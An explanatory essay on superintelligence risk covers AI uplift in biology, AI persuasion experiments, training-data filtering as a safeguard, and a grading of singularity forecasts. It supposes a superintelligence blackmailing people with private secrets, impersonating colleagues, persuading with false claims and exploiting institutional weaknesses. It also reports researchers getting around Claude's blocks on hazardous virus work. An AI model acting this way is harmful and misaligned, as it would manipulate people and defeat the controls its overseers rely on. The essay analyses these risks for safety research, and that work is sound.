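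Later models may help novices more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier, and *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely on it too much as a safeguard. The gains already look larger in work that doesn't involve handling equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Better advice should help in the laboratory too, but only another trial would show how much.

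Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial could read the internet, so the trial tested what a model adds to public records. Even a larger trial of the same design wouldn't measure how access to records affects a model. To measure that, researchers have to give similar models different amounts to read.

Reports from developers suggest that trained scientists are also a concern. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of researchers in unnamed countries trying to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Some got around the restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so these cases don't show that anyone intended harm. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said that AI amplifies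 existing expertise in this area rather than removing the need for it. Experts can read the public papers without AI, so unpublished results and classified files might add more to their abilities.

All these cases involve people using AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. A superintelligence that started one would still need laboratories and materials, or people willing to provide them.

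### Knowledge of people

One way to get that help is to persuade people, and AI is already better at this than skilled humans in at least one setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to persuade a participant to adopt a position on a British political issue. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters who were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes.

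Elite debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who had initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. In a separate experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers.

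Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of AI's advantage in changing political views to the amount of information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A large store of facts is evidently useful to a persuader, but false claims apparently can be too. When the researchers asked people again, usually about ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

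It isn't clear that personal records about a listener would make a superintelligence much more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. If the odds were otherwise even, that would mean winning about 64% of the time. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports much the same result, with GPT-4 beating a human in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic details about the listener. If the comparison is with a human, the figure combines the benefit of the personal data with the benefit of using AI.

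Other results are mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, in which messages tailored to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that found only small effects. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Accurate records might therefore help a superintelligence persuade people partly by preventing such mistakes.

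These experiments mostly used a few facts about each person, such as age and politics, so they provide little evidence about a system that has read ten years of someone's private messages. Besides arguing, such a system could threaten to reveal a secret, or imitate a colleague's writing well enough to pass for her. Intelligence can't replace the records here, because nobody can deduce a stranger's secret from general principles.

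Records of past attempts at persuasion may be more dangerous than personal files. *Artificial Influence* (2023) pointed out that an AI system could adjust its approach using all its earlier conversations, which might outnumber those of any human professional. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts. Many contain personal data, and transcripts that show how far each conversation changed someone's mind could help train more persuasive models.

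### Knowledge of institutions and infrastructure

A system could also do great damage if it gained the use of existing equipment and powers, such as a payment network or a power grid. Manuals, contracts, staff lists and emails show who can authorise an action, which suppliers can reach which systems, and which checks people skip when they are busy. A weakness that no single document reveals may become obvious when somebody reads them together, as with Swanson's papers on fish oil.

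Some people argue that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk replies that a fast attack also requires the information and access to exploit the flaw, and enough time before the defenders respond. A system with all the records would already have most of the information, but it would still need the access and the time.

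Good security can hold even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. If two people must each turn a physical key, knowing the full procedure isn't enough to complete it. Purely digital systems without such barriers are more exposed. Luuk accepts that an AI system can test ideas in them at computer speed and may act before anyone notices.

Direct evidence on this route is very limited. Luuk's evidence comes from a simulation of agents searching for useful capabilities. In its digital version, adding slow approvals to some of the steps cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. But the simulated agent had to wait for each approval and couldn't trick anyone into giving it. No published experiment seems to have varied how many of an institution's records an AI system could access and measured how much harm it could then do.

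### Removing hazardous text from training data

Researchers have tried something closer to this in biology by removing hazardous records before training a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the text, and others received filtered versions. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, or 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore those that looked harmless.

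The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects didn't noticeably fall.

The ignorance was also fairly hard to undo. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much training, and that anyone able to do it could probably do more. They think an attacker may find it harder to collect good enough text than to do the training. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering and often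 raised the models' scores.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous text that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained a model further on hazardous text and supplied the abstract.

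A model trained on filtered data can still use a search tool to look up what it never learned, so filtering alone would not keep that information from a system with access to all records. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company running its own model could use this to let only trusted users connect the model to a restricted library.

The experiment is good evidence that withholding text can make a small model ignorant of a specialised subject, but it can't show that the same would be true of a superintelligence. The models were weak even for their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford have since filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this did less damage to useful abilities and became more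 effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range of scale. That is encouraging, but the largest models were still far from superintelligent.

The resistance may also not come entirely from removing the text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that safe text can still support a model's ability to do the withheld task, and that how the model stores what it has learned affects how quickly further training restores the rest of that ability.

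Filtering training data probably wouldn't keep a model from learning to persuade. Some researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a few documents, but not for general tendencies. A model can learn persuasion from many kinds of writing, including novels, advertisements and ordinary arguments, and a developer couldn't remove all of that and still have a useful model.

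### Limiting knowledge instead of intelligence

Luuk argues that governments and developers should restrict what AI systems know and control, and worry less about limiting their intelligence. A less intelligent system is less useful, so developers have strong reasons not to build one. Even if one company holds back, another can still set off an intelligence explosion. A system of modest intelligence can also be dangerous if it can read a harmful procedure and has the means to follow it.

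He also argues that intelligence speeds up discovery only to a limited extent. In his model, a fraction r of the available ideas are productive. A system picks a productive idea with probability β and otherwise chooses at random, so its chance of success on each attempt is

β + (1 − β)r.

If 1% of ideas are productive, a system with β = 0.9 succeeds about 90% of the time and one with β = 0.1 about 11% of the time. Because each test takes the same time for both, the first is about eight times as fast. It would be at most nine times as fast, however rare good ideas became.

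The limit of nine comes from the two values of β that Luuk chose. With the weakest agent in his simulation, the limit is 1,000. The model also leaves out the possibility that the more intelligent system could invent a quicker test. It is better evidence for the general point that experiments take time than for any particular limit on a superintelligence.

The simulation also gives only weak support for restricting knowledge. Luuk says that agents starting with 10% of the relevant knowledge took longer than agents starting with 70%. That was true when each test was slow, but when tests were fast, a perfect agent that started with 10% needed 9.4 units of time, while a slightly less capable one that started with 70% needed about 13. The two cases also differ in ways other than knowledge, so comparing them can't show how much the missing knowledge mattered.

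A better reason to limit knowledge is that developers already know roughly how to do it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading developers use basic filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal information and some harmful content. The main difficulty is identifying hazardous text in a huge collection. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at that scale a critical challenge, and dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Filtering by one company also doesn't stop a rival from training on everything.

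Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence, so keeping information from it would be an unreliable way to limit its power. Luuk answers that a conclusion reached by reasoning is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but detected it only in 2012.

This answer works better for new science than for knowledge that people already have and have chosen to withhold. A system that meant to cause harm wouldn't need as much proof as a physicist. It might act on a plausible guess and try again if it failed. The remaining literature would also contain many clues, because papers on related topics would narrow down what the withheld work could contain. Filtering out documents on a hazardous subject might therefore stop a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* but only delay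 a superintelligence. The delay could be long if each guess needed a slow experiment, or very short if a simulation was good enough.

Inference is much less useful for arbitrary facts. If a door has a random four-digit code, no amount of thought will narrow down the 10,000 possibilities. The system has to try codes, find a flaw in the lock, or get the code from someone who has it. Private letters, passwords and the results of unpublished experiments are similar to varying degrees. Withholding them can therefore limit even a very intelligent system, as long as it can't break into wherever people keep them.

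Most of the benefits of access don't require one system to have everything. A program that looks for rare side effects needs hospital records from many places, but not an electricity company's staff emails. Giving each system only the records for its own task would lose some unexpected connections between distant subjects. It would also prevent any one system from having the combination of scientific, personal and institutional knowledge that would make a superintelligence with harmful aims hardest to stop.

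## How forecasts of the singularity have fared

People have predicted dates for the singularity since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. The predictions are hard to grade because forecasters often specified the date more clearly than the event.

### The dated claims

Good wrote in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes, that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By late 2026, nobody had built one that met his definition. The size of his error depends on the probability he had in mind, since 55% would have been only slightly less accurate than 50%, while 95% would have been badly overconfident.

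In 1993, Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, but the forecast is hard to grade because "the means" could be a working design or just enough hardware. He also gave a clearer forecast, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He added these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years.

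He still has four years left, but the empty years count against him. Suppose "surprised" meant a 10% chance that it would come after 2030 or never, and he spread the other 90% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. With 22 of those years gone, the chance that it arrives by 2030 is

0.9 × 4/26 ÷ (0.9 × 4/26 + 0.1) ≈ 58%.

So even someone who shared his original odds should now be much less confident. If he had thought the later years were more likely, the drop in confidence would be smaller.

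Kurzweil's two main dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both. The 2029 forecast is unusually testable because in 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000, under detailed rules, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In that test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more chances to identify the machine.

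| Forecast | What would count as success | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | A machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | Failed |
| Vinge: the means to superhuman intelligence by 2023 | A workable way to build it | Deadline passed without a demonstration |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | A greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress | Open, with four years left |
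| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Passing the Turing test under the rules of the bet | Open |
| Kurzweil: singularity in 2045 | People merged with machines and about a million times more intelligent | Open, but the merger has barely begun |

The last row depends on devices that can travel through the brain and make a healthy person more intelligent. None exist yet, though Kurzweil expects them in the 2030s. Current brain implants help patients recover lost abilities. In 2026, for example, researchers used them to let people with paralysis control a digital avatar's speech and gestures, according to C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial*, an Argentine news report.

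### What $1,000 of computing buys

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts are easier to check. According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of a human brain's capacity, around 2023. One cent would buy the same amount around 2037, and $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. For 2026, his curve gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000.

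Graphics cards are among the cheapest sources of computing power. Nvidia's RTX 4090, launched in late 2022 at $1,599, has a peak speed of about 83 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. That is 5.2 × 10¹³ operations a second for $1,000, about 1/190 of what Kurzweil forecast for 2023. The RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, reaches about 105 trillion, which is almost the same speed per dollar and about 1/2,000 of the curve's figure for 2026. These are the manufacturer's peak speeds and launch prices for the card alone, so a complete computer doing real work would deliver less per dollar.

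The gap shrinks if simpler operations count. AI software can often work with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, compared with about four billion for a 32-bit number. The RTX 5090 can do roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or 8.4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. The figure for 2023 is only about 12 times higher, and the one for 2026 is about 130 times higher.

It isn't obvious which unit is right. The early calculators on Kurzweil's chart worked with numbers of many digits, so replacing them with 4-bit arithmetic makes progress look faster than it was. But Kurzweil wanted to compare computers with brains, and nobody knows how precise a brain's "calculations" are. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years from 2025, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations a second around 2032 in 4-bit arithmetic and about eight years later, around 2040, in 32-bit arithmetic.

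The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) shows how much a poor choice of unit can exaggerate a forecast's error. It checks Kurzweil's earlier forecast that a computer costing about $6,000 would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2019. Measured by clock speed, an Apple iMac Pro did about 3 billion operations a second, almost seven million times too few. Measured in floating-point operations, a more expensive version was rated at 11 trillion a second, about 1,800 times too few. The clock-speed figure is too low because it counts one operation per tick, and a modern computer does thousands at once.

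By 2005 he had lowered that forecast without drawing attention to it. On his later curve, a $6,000 computer performs about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 2019, a sixth of the earlier figure.

Missing the hardware target doesn't rule out human-level AI by 2029. The $1,000 price affects when an ordinary person could own such a machine, but a company trying to build the first one can spend billions.

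### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he found in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gives the 86% success rate that his admirers often repeat.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more independent check. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people took part, and one rated all 172. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Excluding the undecidable ratings, about 48% were true or weakly true. A second group of volunteers, recruited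 through another website, was harsher, with 30% of ratings true and 57% false.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, calling for volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. This time he used 105 statements, and 34 people returned 3,078 ratings. The table below shows the results next to those for 2009, as given in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

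| Grader | Predictions for | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

His predictions about virtual reality badly hurt his 2019 score. He claimed that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available, and every volunteer who rated that claim rejected it. He did much better on privacy, where he expected strong encryption to spread while databases still recorded almost everything people did.

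His record is better than the percentages make it look. The predictions were specific claims about a distant future, so random guesses would have been right far less than half the time. Armstrong called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems fair for his predictions about 2009 but a little generous for those about 2019.

### Why the grades differ so much

Much of the gap comes from how loosely a grader reads the wording of a forecast. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked that correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. A stricter reader would say that he changed the meaning of "embedded" and "computer". Kurzweil replied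 that critics shouldn't tie a forecast from the 1990s to later marketing categories, and he has a point, since a smartphone is a personal computer.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses an even looser claim, that by 2010 "computers will disappear". This is absurd if taken literally, but if it means that many computers are too small to notice, it was already true before 2010. Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were so vague that one reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* couldn't tell what would make them true. For example, the reader wondered whether a sentence about employees' own learning meant that employers could no longer tell who was working.

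Whether a forecast's timing was close enough is also a matter of judgement. Kurzweil expected the top supercomputer of 2009 to reach 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. In late 2010, the fastest machine was still nearly eight times slower, and IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine for 2012. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil thought it was off by only a few years. Both were describing the same error, since a quantity that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years.

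He applies the same standard to his bet with Kapor. If a computer passed the test in 2033, he would lose the money but still consider his forecast essentially correct, because he thinks his critics expect the event to take centuries. This is a reasonable point about whose general outlook was better, but a four-year error can matter a great deal to someone choosing an investment or a safety policy based on the date.

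The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would remain mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second part true. The passage scores 50% if it is counted as two predictions and zero if it is counted as one.

The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil only 7%, in *Futurist predictions* (Luu, 2022). He graded a list of predictions from Wikipedia, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the others. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil said life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that it had been rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date from about 2011 to about 2029.

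Luu also shows why a high percentage of correct predictions doesn't necessarily show much foresight. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. Similarly, someone who predicts that most roads will still be ordinary roads in ten years will nearly always be right.

Two commenters on the 2019 results suggested testing whether Kurzweil is right about what will happen but too early. Most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029 if he is ten years early, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. The results so far don't clearly fit either pattern, because he did better on some subjects than others. Another commenter thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done well on software. Speech recognition and translation apps became good enough for everyday use only shortly before 2019, and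 few people in 1999 would have expected that from the programs of the time.

### Are experts any better?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them. If someone gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with 50% probability, he used that year.

He and Kaj Sotala tested two popular jokes about these dates. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. They found more support for the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed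 showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. This widely repeated finding rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that their spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Kurzweil, Good and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

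Armstrong then sorted the predictions made since 2000 by occupation:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups did differ, though each was small. The correction doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, because almost none of the dates they had predicted had arrived. People may also choose to work on general AI because they already think it is close.

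Experts are likely to struggle to predict when human-level AI will arrive. People develop reliable judgement when they make many similar predictions and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody has had that kind of practice with human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting how long steady work will take but poor at predicting new insights. Forecasters who base their predictions on faster hardware assume that no such insight is needed, often without defending the assumption.

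Public predictions are also an unrepresentative sample. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who announce a date in public tend to give earlier ones than similar people who answer a survey. The early public predictions that made AI researchers look foolish came from a handful of people. Donald Michie's survey in the 1970s covered about ten times as many, and most of the computer scientists in it correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

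### What current forecasts are about

Recent forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, but they don't all predict the same event. The earliest well-known date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but its median estimates were later. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was "around 2030".

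Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions for a weak and a stronger form of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in April and May 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
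| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes a two-hour Turing test, exams and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
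| FRI experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Much of the spread comes from the middle column. A system could pass every test in the first row and still be unable to replace an accountant for a month. The second row requires some skill with physical objects, which FRI's definition leaves out. FRI's definition also requires excellence in hundreds of occupations that Metaculus doesn't test. The Metaculus dates depend a little on whether anyone runs the tests.

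This explanation doesn't fit the two AI Impacts dates. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Yet the same survey produced dates 69 years apart, depending on the wording. The researchers may have thought of a narrow set of computer tasks when asked about tasks, and of nurses and plumbers when asked about occupations. A date from a survey like this is therefore a rough impression, and its exact year deserves little weight.

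FRI's dates are easy to read as more certain than they are, because they apply only if the event happens this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is about 40%. This figure is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

None of these surveys included a question about the date of the singularity itself. To estimate that date, a forecaster must add the time from human-level AI to whatever follows it, and forecasters disagree about how long that will actually take. Kurzweil allows 16 years. *AI 2027* allows less than one, because it predicts that AI will speed up AI research enormously.

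### Too fast and too slow

Enthusiasts have made more failed predictions about AI than sceptics have. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) starts its list of failures with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers had hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on thinking machines in one summer. The list also includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI. In 1965 he mocked the chess programs of the day for being unable to play even at amateur level, and two years later one of them beat him. Kurzweil was slightly too cautious about chess. He expected a computer to beat the world champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

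Both sides were wrong about hardware after 2005. In his review of Kurzweil's book that year, Quiggin noted that the chip industry had plans for only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nvidia's 2022 card offered about a thousand times as much computing per dollar as Kurzweil's figure for 2005. This was ten times the increase expected from the industry's plans, but only a hundredth of what Kurzweil's curve projected.

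More recently, cautious forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would achieve particular test results. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

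This is a good reason to move FRI's date of 2050 somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. AI has improved fastest on tasks that are easy to score, so a forecaster could greatly underestimate how well AI would do at an olympiad and still be right that replacing every lawyer and manager will take decades.

Some forecasts have also stopped fitting the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If the joke held, the expected date would get one year later every year. Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the expected date for machines that do every task better than people became 13 years earlier, moving from 2060 to 2047. The researchers may have learned something from the new language models, or they may have overreacted to ChatGPT.
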